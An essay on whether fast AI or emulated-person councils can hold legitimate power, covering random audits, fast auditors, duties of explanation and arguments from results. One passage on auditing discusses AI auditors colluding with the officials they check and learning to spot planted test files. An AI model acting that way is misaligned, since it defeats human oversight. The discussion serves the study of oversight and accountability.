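Call a decision improper if it breaches the charter or rests on a serious mistake. Honest officials can still make such decisions. If a share *p* of all decisions is improper and the panel examines *n* of them at random, the chance that it finds at least one is:

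1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1% of decisions are improper, each decision the panel draws has a 99% chance of being sound, and the chance that 299 in a row are all sound is just under 5%. So a panel that reviews 299 decisions, which takes 15 days, has a 95% chance of finding at least one improper decision, though it would need much longer to find rarer faults.

| Share of decisions that are improper | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Time the panel needs | Improper decisions the council makes in that time |
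|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 15 days | about 75 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 150 days | about 75 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 4 years | about 75 |

The last column does not change because the panel always sees 4% of decisions, and 4% of 75 is three. By the time the panel can be fairly sure of having found at least one improper decision, it will on average have found three and missed 72. A random audit is therefore a good way to estimate how often the council goes wrong, but it corrects few of the individual wrongs. A family that loses its heating through an improper decision has a one in 25 chance that the panel will look at its case.

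If the panel examines 299 decisions and finds nothing wrong, citizens have good grounds to think that fewer than 1% are improper. But a rate just below 1% would still mean about 7,000 improper decisions between elections. The calculation also assumes that the panel recognises every improper decision it examines. If it misses half of them, it needs 598 samples and 30 days for the same assurance, and it cannot tell from its own results that it is missing any.

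An average can also hide who suffers from the errors. *The Limits of Instrumental Proceduralism* (2022) argues that even a highly reliable procedure must not let its failures fall on the same people. Suppose only 1 in 10,000 grid decisions is improper, but every improper one affects the same mountain town. The town suffers an improper decision about every 20 days, while the audit shows an excellent record and has only about a 50% chance of finding any of these cases within a year.

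The townspeople would notice much sooner. The panel could reserve ten places a day for complaints and fill the other ten at random. It would need 30 days instead of 15 to complete a random sample of 299, but it could hear from the town within the first month. The random half would still be necessary, because people don't complain about wrongs they cannot see.

### Auditors as fast as the council

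A parliament might appoint auditors, either AI systems or emulated people, who run at the council's speed and read every record in full. The council's members could also check one another. Schmidt and Wood think a deliberating body might hold itself to account if no member has much more power or voice than the rest. They also report that the European Commission's growing attention to internal accountability has not solved its problems with public accountability. Outside auditors would be more independent, but citizens could not follow their work either, which leaves open who would check the auditors.

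The human panel would at least have much less to check. Suppose 5 of each day's 500 decisions are improper, and the auditors flag four of them along with five sound ones. The panel can examine all nine and confirm the four improper decisions every day. With random sampling alone, it would find one improper decision every five days.

The panel can use its 11 remaining places each day to sample the 491 decisions that the auditors passed, one of which is improper. This lets humans check the auditors, but slowly, because the panel would need about 1,470 samples, or four and a half months, for a 95% chance of finding an improper decision that they missed.

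The panel could also test the auditors directly by slipping faulty decisions, which the panel had written and the council would not carry out, into their files and counting how many they flagged. The panel members wouldn't have to be as fast or as clever as the auditors, since they would know which files were faulty. However, they could only plant the kinds of fault that humans had thought of, and clever auditors might learn to recognise a planted file.

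The auditors must also differ from the officials they check. Kolt (2026) warns in *Superintelligence and Law* that AI agents in different legal roles may run on the same few models. An agent that drafts laws and an agent that judges cases could then share the same values and errors. An emulated auditor copied from the same person as an official would probably approve of much that the official did. Auditors and officials would also spend a thousand subjective years together in one calendar year, and the auditors could gradually stop challenging them. Parliament could restart the auditors every week from saved copies that had never met the council, but like restarted officials, they would lose what they had learned.

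Rost thinks the problem is deeper. Citizens cannot trust a body's good record without an independent evaluation, the evaluator needs suitable measures, and judging whether those measures are suitable may take abilities the overseers lack. He accepts that weaker supervisors can partially oversee stronger AI models, but supervising a model in an experiment is very different from supervising a government.

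The regress is less serious for a council that is only fast, because a human with enough time can follow any single finding the auditors make, and she needs to follow only a few. Extra time would not help if the council's reasoning were also too difficult for her.

### Rules that change faster than people can learn them

Citizens have to obey a council as well as watch it, and Kolt fears that AI lawmakers could produce rules too quickly for people to know what the law is at a given time. He draws on the legal philosophers Lon Fuller and Joseph Raz, who hold that the rule of law requires stable laws. He argues that rules that adapted in real time would lack the generality and publicity that law requires, and that enforcing them would be an exercise of arbitrary power. He allows that AI systems might also write more consistent laws, which would strengthen the rule of law.

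Most grid decisions require nothing of the public. An instruction to a power station binds its operators, and households only have to live with the effects. But if the grid council decided when people could charge their cars and changed the hours several times a day, few drivers would keep up. Their cars could download the current hours and comply automatically, much as some heating systems already respond to changing electricity prices, and most people would probably accept that.

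Drivers would have reason to object if the council fined them for charging at the wrong time, since a driver whose car had lost its connection would have had no real chance to learn the rule. Kolt also worries about "perfect enforcement", in which AI agents detect and punish even the smallest breach. People who wanted to challenge a rule in court might then face the penalty before they could make their case. If the rules changed quickly too, a driver could be fined for breaking a rule within hours of the council issuing it. A charter could prevent this by forbidding penalties under any rule that citizens had not had, say, a month to learn.

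Pension rules are easier to learn, since only 12 appear in a year, but a worker cannot rely on them to stay the same. At 30 she has to decide how much to save privately, and 420 more rules will appear before she retires at 65. Even if she learned every rule on the day it appeared, she might still be unable to plan. Long notice would help her, and so would a guarantee that new rules could not reduce the pension she had already earned.

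The pension council could hardly object to such limits. People still age and earn wages at the ordinary rate, however fast its officials think, so it has no more reason than a human ministry to keep changing the rules. It may have less reason, because its officials can think for 82 subjective years before issuing each rule.

### Does good procedure deserve the effort?

Panels, auditors, delays and consultations cost money, and some scholars doubt that procedure deserves so much attention. Steffek (2019), in *The limits of proceduralism*, sees throughput legitimacy as part of a broader turn to procedure in political science and public administration. As Schmidt and Wood report his argument, throughput is a hybrid of input and output without the moral force of either. It requires institutions to follow standards of good governance but does not prompt more fundamental questions about those institutions.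 He also doubts that people turn against the EU because of its procedures. EU institutions have struggled with mass migration and economic stagnation, and he does not expect fine-tuning their procedures to provide the answers.

Parker (2018) criticizes the ideal of deliberation behind openness and inclusiveness. *A genealogy of EU discourses and practices of deliberative governance* traces the ideal's history in the EU to the Forward Studies Unit, a think tank inside the Commission. In the late 1990s, the Unit's writers argued that no expert has a definitive model of society, so officials should bring together people with different models and let them learn from one another. The legitimacy of a policy would then depend heavily on how inclusive and open that process was.

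The EU's later practice fell well short of this. Schmidt and Wood quote Parker's judgment that one scheme for coordinating national policies seemed to include many participants but left power with the member states' governments. Parker thinks the theory is also at fault, because people who seek agreement have to share some starting points, and those who reject them get left out. In the EU, he argues, this excluded people who wanted decisions to stay with national parliaments and majorities, and people who strongly opposed the EU's market-making.

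Both criticisms apply more strongly to a fast council. Writing reports and answering letters takes up much of a human official's working day, so a ministry that does it well shows some commitment. The same work takes a fast official moments of clock time. The grid council could explain every decision and answer every letter promptly and courteously, even letters from people who think no such body should govern them, and citizens would still learn little about whether they ought to have such a council at all.

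Schmidt and Wood largely accept the theoretical criticism but think the critics expect too much of the concept. They never meant good procedure to stand alone, since it cannot replace good results or participation. The concept is useful because it helps researchers find particular faults, as when Kröger found that interest groups were remote from their members.

That is a reasonable defence of a modest claim, but it requires a way to tell good procedure from bad. *How to Produce and Measure Throughput Legitimacy?* (2021), a systematic literature review, finds that measurement is a problem and calls for more precise and complete indicators. For a fast council, the share of improper decisions in a random sample would be a much better indicator than the number of reports it published.

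Procedure also matters because of what happens when it fails, as it did in the scandal that brought down the Santer Commission and overshadowed its achievements. Commissioner Edith Cresson later had to appear before a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice, and Bovens counts the damage the resulting publicity did to her image and career among the consequences of being called to account. According to Parker, the next president, Romano Prodi, launched administrative reforms and revived the Forward Studies Unit's work on governance, so he evidently did not think good policies alone would restore the Commission's standing.

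This could happen even to honest officials, because an honest mistake and a favour to a friend can look the same in a file. Citizens who learn that the panel has found three improper decisions will wonder about the ones it did not examine. In an ordinary government, an inquiry could go through the remaining files and might clear the officials' names. The panel would need 25 years to do this for one year of the grid council's work. Fast auditors could finish far sooner, but citizens would then have to trust the auditors.

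## Must citizens be able to understand the council's reasons?

If the grid council leaves a family without heating on a winter night, the family can learn from an audit how often the council makes mistakes, but not why it chose their street. Most people would want a reason. Some philosophers think that a government that can't give one lacks the right to rule, even if its officials are honest and its decisions are good.

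### From the right to rule to a duty to explain

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that when a few people can shape the lives of many who cannot do the same in return, the many are less free, less equal and less in control of their common life. Lazar thinks good results may outweigh these objections to such power but do not answer them. To answer them, rulers must use their power in the right way and have the right to use it.

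He calls the right way of using power "procedural legitimacy", which means that rulers keep to a limited task, apply public rules consistently, let people contest decisions and can lose their jobs if they fail. He calls the right to use power "proper authority", and he assumes that those who govern get it from democratic authorisation. Legitimacy in the sense of a right to rule covers both.

Under the publicity requirement, a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether her rulers meet these two conditions. Lazar imagines a state that uses its power for good ends, but whose citizens have no way to find out whether it follows proper procedures or who authorised it. He thinks it is almost true by definition that this state fails both conditions. Citizens can learn how officials decide only if officials can explain it, so officials owe the community explanations.

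The step about publicity is open to doubt, because a council could perhaps be legitimate although nobody could tell, just as a man can be innocent although nobody could ever prove it. Lazar replies that equality, unlike innocence, depends partly on how people understand their relationship. If you cannot tell whether your rulers treat you as an equal, he argues, they do not. That is debatable, since a mother may treat her two children as equals in a will that neither ever reads. His point about control is harder to dispute, because citizens who cannot detect a breach of the rules cannot do anything about it, so the rules bind the rulers only as far as the rulers choose. This applies even when officials are honest, because citizens do not know that they are.

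Authorisation has to be public too. Lazar imagines a town that picks 100 litter constables by a secret computer draw and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up rubbish that you did not drop. Since nobody can establish that she is a constable, he concludes that the town has failed to give her any authority. The grid council and the pension council do not have this problem, because citizens elect them openly, but citizens struggle to find out how the councils use their power.

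### Who should get the explanation

Lawyers often treat explanation as a right of the person a decision affects. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which such a right gives people the illusion of a remedy but little real help. They point out that privacy law has long placed unreasonable burdens on ordinary people by expecting them to enforce their own rights. If the grid council cut off 50,000 homes and sent each of them the full file, very few households would benefit from it.

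Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, go further and argue that in most cases citizens have no right to an explanation, either of a particular bureaucratic decision or based on what they can reasonably accept. The research group MINT's notice of the article, *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* (2025), reports that they find a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

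Lazar's argument survives much of this criticism because he thinks officials owe explanations mainly to the political community, so a parliament, a court or a newspaper can ask on everyone's behalf. The council need not explain every decision, but it must be able to explain any decision if asked. Depending on the stakes and what is feasible, it may explain the system that produces its decisions rather than individual decisions. Even if no individual has a right to an explanation, citizens could not check a government that could not explain itself to anybody.

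### Records and reasons

A council could publish all its information without giving citizens its reasons. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) summarises a way to distinguish the two from Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari. On their view, a public authority fails a basic test of democratic legitimacy if it cannot connect an outcome to the relevant facts and rules in a way that the people affected can follow.

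The grid council's 432,000-word transcript of one decision would not pass that test by itself, but two sentences might: "Demand was 3% above supply, and our rule is to cut off the district that has lost the fewest hours this year, unless it contains a hospital. Yours had lost the fewest." The family could then check the rule against the charter, compare their district's outages with those of other districts, and object if their district contains a hospital. The transcript would show how the debate went, but they need only the part that bears on the result.

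An explanation can also feel satisfying without being good. Lazar defines an explanation as information that leads its audience to a justified understanding, and he points out that followers of a conspiracy theory feel they understand politics very well.

### Hidden, incomprehensible or too long

Sometimes citizens don't know the reasons for a decision because somebody is keeping them secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS, a program that estimates an offender's risk of committing another crime, as long as they received warnings about its limitations. Rost writes that COMPAS is a simple statistical model, and that the only reason citizens could not inspect it was that its developer claimed its workings as a trade secret.

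Rost separates this kind of case, which he calls opacity, from incomprehensibility. Opaque reasoning is hidden for now, but it could be revealed by better tools for interpreting AI systems or, in the case of COMPAS, by a developer willing to disclose it. We could not follow incomprehensible reasoning even if we had every step in front of us, because it relies on mental operations that humans cannot perform. He thinks only incomprehensibility is a structural obstacle to legitimacy. A judge's 200-page opinion may be difficult to read, but a diligent reader can follow it because she and the judge have the same kind of mind.

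Speed alone does not make reasoning opaque or incomprehensible. An emulated official who thinks a thousand times faster than the person she was copied from still thinks the same kind of thoughts, and an AI system could be fast without being harder to understand than a person. A citizen could understand any one of the grid council's 500 daily decisions, but she would not have time to review them all.

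The pension council is a stranger case because the reasoning behind a single decision is so long. A person reading without sleep would need 49 years to get through a month's debate. The debate is comprehensible by Rost's standard, since a sufficiently diligent reader could follow it in principle. It would still not satisfy Lazar, because a reasonably competent citizen cannot spend 49 years reading it.

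The council could give her something shorter. Finding a good argument often takes much longer than checking it. The council may have spent much of its 82 years on dead ends, and the reasons for the final rule might fit into 200 pages. Readers could check whether the rule keeps the pension fund solvent on the stated forecasts, and they could dispute the forecasts. They could not easily check a claim that no better rule exists, because they would have to repeat the search. But the council could publish the best alternatives it rejected, with its reasons, and anyone who thought of a better rule could propose it.

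Some good rules may have no short justification. A charter could forbid the pension council to issue them, for example by requiring each rule to come with a justification of at most 200 pages that a competent outsider can follow. But Rost points out that a superintelligent agent whose advantage came from thinking in ways humans cannot would lose that advantage if it had to reason within human limits. A council whose only advantage is speed would lose less, because it could spend its 82 years looking for the best rule that it could explain briefly.

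Even a council that differed from its citizens only in speed could become harder to understand over time. Its officials would develop shared concepts and shorthand, and within a calendar year their notes might be as hard for outsiders to follow as papers in an academic field they had never studied. The officials would need to keep explaining themselves to outsiders to avoid losing the ability.

### What each council can explain

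The pension council is well placed to meet the publicity requirement. At 250 words a minute, a citizen could read a 200-page justification in a little over five hours, and all twelve of a year's justifications in about 64 hours. Most people wouldn't, but they could read a summary and rely on journalists, trade unions and parliamentary staff to read the full text. Abiri recommends this kind of layering, with short summaries for the public and links to fuller material for watchdogs and researchers.

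The grid council makes too many decisions for citizens to follow the reasons for each one. But they can understand its standing policy and full explanations of a small sample of decisions. The policy might be 50 pages long and state which homes lose power first, how the council weighs repair costs against the risk of a failure, and what counts as an emergency. A citizen could read it in under an hour and a half.

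Abiri proposes something similar for AI systems that cannot explain every output. Their operators would publish stable principles, send short, plain-language letters when a decision has significant consequences, and give people a way to have a decision reconsidered. He also wants a log of changes and advance notice of important ones. Both would matter a great deal for the grid council, because it could rewrite its policy every hour and leave citizens studying a version no longer in use.

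A standing policy explains decisions only if the council follows it. The citizens' panel could test this on the 20 decisions it examines each day. Before opening the council's answer, panel members would read the facts of each case and write down what the policy seems to require. If they were usually right, the policy would explain much of what the council decides. If they were wrong half the time, the council would be relying on other reasons, perhaps precedents it had never published. Abiri warns that people see a document as theatre when it drifts away from practice.

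Nobody would run this test on the other 480 decisions, so citizens could only infer that the council had followed its policy in those too. Lazar's requirement allows for that, since he thinks legitimacy comes in degrees and that we don't need to understand every detail of the systems that govern us. The grid council could meet the requirement reasonably well, and the pension council could do so better.

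Some explanations would be dangerous to publish. A full account of why the grid council protects one substation before another could help saboteurs. Lazar discusses a similar problem with armed forces and suggests that they explain themselves to elected representatives in a secure setting. The panel or a parliamentary committee could hear the sensitive parts of the grid council's policy in the same way.

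### Reasons written afterwards

A council might prefer to debate in private and publish its reasons once it has decided. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht (2020) defend this approach in *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making*, arguing that the public gains more from a short justification that names whoever is responsible than from access to the whole process. Officials under public scrutiny may avoid asking naive questions or changing their minds, and a flood of documents is of little use to anybody. Short justifications let citizens react when something is obviously wrong, without having to monitor the council constantly.

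The argument concerns perceived legitimacy, and people may accept a justification that is false. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht admit that the argument rests on many assumptions and guesses. Lazar distinguishes a justification, which shows that a decision was permissible, from an explanation, which shows how it came about. Suppose a minister gives a contract to her cousin's firm because of the family tie, and the firm also made the best offer. She can justify the contract by pointing to the offer, but an explanation would have to mention the cousin.

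So a justification after the fact is a problem mainly because it may leave out how the officials really decided, and less because it comes late. Lateness does weaken one benefit of having to give reasons, though. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht quote John Stuart Mill's view that an official who has to account for his actions must work out what he will say before he acts. The grid council would hardly need to, because if a reporter asked about a power cut one minute after it began, the officials would have had almost 17 subjective hours to prepare an answer. The charter could restore the discipline of working out reasons in advance by requiring the council to file them before each decision took effect, which would delay an emergency decision by a few seconds at most.

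Requiring a fast council to explain its decisions does not hold it to a higher standard than human officials, who also hide their motives and often do not know them. Lazar argues that an institution can explain a decision without anyone knowing its officials' private motives. A court can state which procedure it followed, what evidence it used, what rationale it gave and whether it treated similar cases alike, even if the judge disliked the defendant's looks. A fast council can give the same information.

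A summary written by the council may persuade citizens without reporting what moved the officials. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht accept that officials may dress up their decisions, but doubt that they behave as differently in private as people imagine. They cite Naurin's finding that even EU lobbyists have to present serious arguments behind closed doors. This is somewhat reassuring, but lobbyists may still have other reasons for making those arguments.

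Honest officials could still misremember a long debate, or give most space to the considerations that are easiest to explain. With AI systems, the methods used to explain a model's output after the event may also be unreliable. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) reports a proof that some widely used methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. The paper still defends approximate explanations if researchers admit their limits and test them rigorously, but its defence covers only models that help scientists make discoveries and excludes generative AI, so it gives a government only modest support for relying on such explanations.

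If a fast council saved copies of its officials before each grid decision, the panel could test a summary by running the copies again with one fact changed. Suppose the summary says that the council spared a district because many frail people live there. The panel could change only the number of frail residents and see whether the copies still spared the district. Each run would take less than three minutes of clock time, and repeating it several times would show how much the decision varied by chance. This resembles what Lazar calls a counterfactual explanation, which changes a feature that ought to be irrelevant, such as race, to see whether the outcome changes. He warns that other facts can stand in for race, so one such test cannot rule out discrimination.

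Rerunning a pension decision in full would take another month and 82 more years of each emulated official's life, which is a lot to ask of them. The panel could instead give the written justification to human actuaries who had heard none of the debate. If it did not convince them, either the argument was weak or the council had left something out. Their approval would show that the rule was defensible, but not that the council had adopted it for the published reasons.

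### What an explanation has to show

Lazar thinks that citizens don't need detailed accounts of how an AI model works. They need to know whether the council is keeping to its rules, and they can learn this from fairly ordinary facts. His example is Robodebt, an Australian system that sent thousands of debt notices to people it calculated had been overpaid benefits. Its mistakes fell most heavily on those who could least afford them. A lawsuit revealed that the system had applied a rule it should not have used, based on averaging people's incomes. People could see what was wrong without knowing much about computing.

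The same kinds of fact would do for the grid council:

| What citizens need to find out | An explanation that would help | One that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Which rule the council applied | The rule in force at the time, in plain words | "We acted fairly, as the charter requires" |
| What evidence it used | The forecasts and outage records behind the cut | "We considered all relevant evidence" |
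| Whether it treats similar districts alike | The facts that would have changed the decision | The average length of power cuts nationwide |
| Whether small errors could have changed the result | How the decision changes if the demand forecast is slightly wrong | A single figure for the council's confidence |
| Who is responsible | The officials who decided and the clause that empowered them | "The system selected your district" |
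| Whether these reasons moved the council | Reasons filed beforehand, which reruns support | A polished summary that nobody can test |

If any explanation in the middle column were false, someone might discover it. The statements in the right-hand column are compatible with almost anything the council might have done, so citizens would learn very little from them even if they were all true.

If no one could understand how a council of AI systems reasoned, the council could still give citizens the rule, the evidence and the names of those responsible, but it could not explain why it weighed the evidence as it did. Rost suggests confining such an agent to areas where people can assess it by its outcomes. By that standard, the council might run the electricity grid, where results show within hours, but it should not set pensions.

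## What is the case for saying that good results are enough?

Rost would let people judge an agent by its outcomes when they cannot understand it, and this small concession suggests a larger one. If results are reason enough to let such a body run the electricity grid, they may be reason enough to let it run anything it does well. In that case, a fast council may have just as much right to rule when citizens cannot follow it. Similarly, few airline passengers understand what the pilot is doing, and hardly any would want a vote on it.

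### The argument from results

Philosophers call this way of thinking instrumentalism. For a fast council, the argument goes like this:

1. Governments exist to serve the people they govern, by protecting their rights and solving problems they cannot solve on their own.
2. A form of government is therefore a tool, and the right one for a country is whichever would serve people best over time, out of those the country could actually have.
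3. Nobody has a right to share in power over other people if her share would leave those people worse off.
4. On some matters, a fast council that citizens cannot follow would serve people better than any alternative, including a slower council that they could follow.
5. So on those matters, the fast council has the right to rule.

In the second premise, "best" need not mean "richest". According to the American philosopher Richard Arneson, who has defended instrumentalism since the 1990s, an instrumentalist may care about how happy people are, how fairly a society shares out its resources, or how far people treat one another as equals (*Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, 2019). An instrumentalist can therefore object to a council that makes its citizens prosperous but oppresses them, by counting the oppression as a bad result.

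The third premise is that people have no basic right to a vote, and Arneson defends it with a story. Five strangers are in danger on a mountain so steep that they have to rope themselves together. Three are experienced climbers and two are beginners. The beginners say that everyone's life depends on the route, so everyone should have an equal vote on it. Arneson thinks the experienced climbers may refuse, and may even force the beginners to follow them, because nobody has a right to take part in a decision if her taking part makes it worse and others suffer as a result.

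Letting the three take charge might seem acceptable only because it is an emergency. Arneson answers by imagining a mountain so tall that the five spend their whole lives climbing down it, and he thinks the case for letting them do so is just as good. Some might also dislike living under a boss. He replies that a government is more distant than a boss on the same rope. He does not feel bullied by legislators who pass bills he dislikes, and he thinks this is because he never meets them, not because he had a vote. He also doesn't think the three are forcing the beginners for the beginners' own good, since the two would be free to go down alone if they could do so without making things worse for the others. This point applies well to a power grid, where a household that wants to take its own risks can buy a generator, but one that overloads the network puts its neighbours' heating at risk.

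In another of Arneson's examples, a boat full of refugees sinks off a crowded beach. Everyone who can help without unreasonable sacrifice has a duty to do so, and if only the trained lifeguards can organise an effective rescue, the sunbathers can fulfil their duty only by taking the lifeguards' orders. Arneson argues that government is similar because life without it puts vulnerable people in danger. He concludes that people have a duty to support a government that works, and that if only a nondemocratic government would work, which he calls a "big if", they have a duty to cooperate with it.

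The two stories support different parts of the right to rule. In his *Introductory Handout* (2010) for a course on democracy, Arneson, following the philosopher David Estlund, separates a state's permission to enforce its commands from its moral power to oblige people to obey them. The climbers' story supports the permission, since they may make the beginners comply. The sunbathers' story supports the power, since they ought to comply even if nobody makes them. A grid council that fined drivers for charging their cars at the wrong hour would need the permission. It would also need the power if it wanted to say that drivers who escape the fine still do wrong.

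The right to vote can fail to protect people. Arneson imagines a society much like Northern Ireland in the mid-twentieth century, where Catholics can vote, speak and organise freely, but a permanent Protestant majority passes laws that keep them in an inferior position. He thinks a society can be viciously unequal even if its procedures are democratic.

Arneson denies that any of this gives clever people a right to rule, because experts might make better laws and still leave people worse off. Sharing power may encourage people to care about the public good and cooperate, and the decline of these habits might harm them more than the better laws help them. So the pension council's 82 subjective years of thought about each rule support its claim to govern only if they make people's lives go better.

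Arneson himself supports democracy because he thinks it produces the best results in a wide range of modern conditions. *Power, not Wisdom* observes that few people dispute democracy's superior record in the twentieth century, even though many now worry about how little voters know. Instrumentalists therefore have to defend the fourth premise with evidence, but no fast council has a track record.

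### How good is good enough?

People who say that results are enough may mean any of three things:

- Results always suffice. Whichever body would produce the best results has the right to rule.
- Results suffice above a threshold. A body has the right to rule if its results are good enough, even if another body would do slightly better.
- Results suffice under supervision. A body may rule on the strength of its results if citizens set its goals and can check whether it meets them.

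Arneson holds that results are always enough. *Debate*, an earlier defence of the view, claims that a legitimate democracy is legitimate because it has better consequences over time than any feasible alternative. The test is purely comparative. Arneson says that an undemocratic government for Canada could be defended even if it would govern miserably, as long as every other system the country could have would be slightly worse.

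The threshold version resembles the way countries license doctors, who have to be competent but do not have to be the best available. To see how the two tests differ, suppose that each household's hours without power are the only result that matters, and that three hours a year is good enough:

| Hours without power per household each year | Who may run the grid if only the best will do | Who may run it if three hours is good enough |
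|---|---|---|
| Human engineers 5.0, council 4.9 | Council | Neither |
| Human engineers 5.0, council 2.0 | Council | Council |
| Human engineers 2.5, council 2.0 | Council | Either |
| Council 2.0, newer council 1.9 | Newer council | Either |

The top row is a problem for the threshold version, because somebody has to run the grid even if nobody runs it well. The natural rule for such cases is to fall back on comparing the candidates. The bottom row is a problem for Arneson's version. If a developer released a slightly better system every few months, each council would lose its right to rule as soon as its successor was ready. An instrumentalist could reply that frequent changes of government are themselves a bad result, so the newer council would have to be better by enough to outweigh the harm of the change.

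The third row shows the most important difference. When human engineers also clear the threshold, the threshold version lets citizens keep them and accept an extra half hour without power each year in order to have officials they can question. Arneson's version allows this only if the questioning itself improves people's lives more than the extra half hour of power would. But somebody has to set the threshold, and if citizens do, they are already setting the council's goals.

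Arneson does set some limits. He considers a party that monopolizes power but respects free speech, personal liberty and equal opportunity, and concedes that it might have to suppress its opponents to stay in power. He answers that a state that can survive only through unjust repression should let another replace it.

### Helping people do what they already have reason to do

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks how anything could justify subjecting one's own will to someone else's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority has to serve the people under it by helping them act on reasons they already have.

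Raz's main condition is that a person would act better on these reasons by trying to follow the authority's directives than by relying on her own judgment. A patient has reason to take the dose that will cure her, and she is more likely to get it right by following the pharmacist's label than by guessing. A further condition is that it must be more important for her to get the matter right than to decide it for herself. A matchmaker with an excellent record still has no authority to tell her whom to marry, because she ought to make that choice herself, even if she makes it badly.

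The grid council fits this account well. On a cold evening, every household has reason not to overload the network, since its own heating and its neighbours' depend on it, but no household can tell how close the network is to its limit. An instruction not to charge the car until eleven o'clock helps people do what they would want if they knew what the council knows. They don't need to follow the council's debates. The council's speed helps its case, since an instruction based on the state of the network an hour ago may be wrong.

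On Raz's account, authority can also vary by person and by subject. The council might have authority over most households' charging but none over an engineer who runs her house from her own batteries and understands them better than the council does. It would have no authority over how warm people should keep their bedrooms.

The pension council fares worse because of Raz's condition about deciding for oneself. Some of the council's questions are technical, such as how large a reserve the fund needs. Others concern how long people should work and how much the young should pay to support the old. A worker may reasonably think that she should decide when she retires, even if a wise council would choose better for her. It is less clear whether the condition applies to sharing costs between generations, because nobody can decide that alone. The condition protects an individual's choices, and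 it is a further claim that a whole people should also make some choices for itself. A democrat would probably accept that claim, and Arneson would reject it.

Raz's account has limits even where it fits. Rost reads it as applying only where people can independently judge how well the authority performs, which makes it closer to the supervised version than it first appears. *Raz on Authority and Democracy* argues that if a democracy really gives people moral reasons to comply, this is partly because of the morality of its procedures. Governments also use coercion, unlike a pharmacist's label, and the paper adds that many people believe coercion requires a justification that can be given, at least in principle, to every individual.

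### Rule by those who know more

The American philosopher Jason Brennan is the best-known recent advocate of epistocracy, which means giving more political power to people who know more. According to Rost, Brennan argues that voters' demonstrated incompetence justifies restricting participation. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill had already proposed giving everyone a vote and giving extra votes to educated people or those who passed an examination.

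The case rests on harm to others, not on the idea that knowledgeable people deserve a reward. Voters make decisions on one another's behalf, so an ignorant vote harms people who never agreed to bear it, much as an ignorant juror does. Brennan also points out, as Arneson reports, that a democracy can be illiberal and a government without elections can be liberal, although democracies have a much better record of protecting personal freedom. He doubts Mill's hope that taking part in politics makes people wiser, since studies of real democracies have not confirmed it. Arneson replies that the question is how citizens would have turned out under a different system, which these studies do not settle.

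A fast council looks like the ideal epistocracy. The pension council gives each rule a human lifetime's worth of thought, while a voter may think about a pension reform only for the length of a bus ride. Rost thinks a superintelligent governor would carry Brennan's argument to its logical extreme. Such a governor might also answer an older objection, which Rost takes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, that no identifiable group of would-be guardians has ever shown the knowledge and virtue the job requires. Even if we assume the officials are honest, they would still have to demonstrate their knowledge through their results.

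Arneson's own objection is harder to answer. An examination can find people who reason well and know a lot about public affairs, but they can use their skill for bad ends as easily as good ones. He thinks nobody has any idea how to build a neutral test for moral judgment. Extra thinking time does not remove this difficulty. After a thousand subjective years, the grid council would know precisely how each way of rotating power cuts affects each district, but it would still have to choose between sparing frail people and sharing the cuts equally among districts.

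Arneson also considers giving power to a party with the right principles instead of to clever people. He calls this the "Bolshevik strategy" and notes that its historical record is horrible. If citizens have ratified a council's charter, the council avoids the worst of this, since the public chooses the principles. But someone who defends the council by relying on its charter is no longer claiming that results are enough.

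### Serving the public as a democratic standard

Steffek (2015), in *The output legitimacy of international organizations and the global public interest*, argues that a body has democratic output legitimacy to the extent that its results serve the public interest. Most people who contrast results with democracy equate output legitimacy with efficiency, but building a railway under budget does not serve the public interest if the railway benefits only the minister's friends. Steffek says democratic output legitimacy depends on a body's ability to keep powerful factions in check, protect human rights, and make well-informed, high-quality decisions.

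Steffek concludes that such bodies may need some shelter from the political process. In an earlier paper, *The democratic output legitimacy of international organizations*, he warned that attempts to give people more say can strengthen powerful countries against weak ones and well-organised industry lobbies against everyone else. A fast council makes this danger worse, because only groups with their own AI systems could reply to it in time. By his argument, the council could be more democratic if it stopped taking their replies.

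This defence of a council of honest officials is attractive because it uses the democrat's own concern for equality to argue against participation. But Steffek also sees a danger in it, which he calls technocratic paternalism: officials decide on the basis of the interests they assume citizens have, and never have to face the interests citizens say they have.

Suppose that the grid council assumes people care most about warmth, so during shortages it keeps the heating on and turns off the street lights. Judged by home heating, its results are excellent. Cleaners who walk home at four in the morning would have disagreed with its assumption, but the council didn't ask them, and the heating figures would never show the mistake. This can happen even when officials are honest and careful, because they are serving the public interest as they understand it.

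Steffek would allow a broad debate about the public interest when people need one, while keeping powerful factions from dominating it. A country could do this for the grid council by debating its priorities once a year and leaving daily decisions to the council. Citizens would then set the goals, so Steffek's position is close to the supervised version. He wants officials to be shielded from pressure but still open to being told that they have misunderstood what people need.

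### A problem that moves in minutes

Consultation and explanation take time, and sometimes the delay does more harm than the consultation does good. On 14 August 2003, a cascade of failures on the power network cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Once under way, the cascade took less than ten minutes. A body that meets monthly cannot stop a failure that fast, however fairly it represents the public.

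Suppose a fault on the imaginary grid cuts off another 1,000 homes every minute until somebody isolates it. The grid council could think for almost 17 subjective hours and still act within one minute, when 1,000 homes had lost power. A panel that took an hour to assemble would act after 60,000 had. If everyone waited for a monthly meeting, all of the country's four million or so homes would lose power in less than three days. People in those homes could fairly complain that nobody had protected them, and a meeting open to the public would be little comfort.

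Scharpf's account of output legitimacy is compatible with this argument, because it requires governments to be able to act as well as safe from abuse. The principle of subsidiarity also supports it up to a point. Rost notes that the principle favours a higher authority for problems that existing institutions cannot handle, but he adds that local self-government has a value of its own, which can outweigh a gain in efficiency. Without a limit of this kind, the same reasoning would let a council that outperformed people at everything claim every decision.

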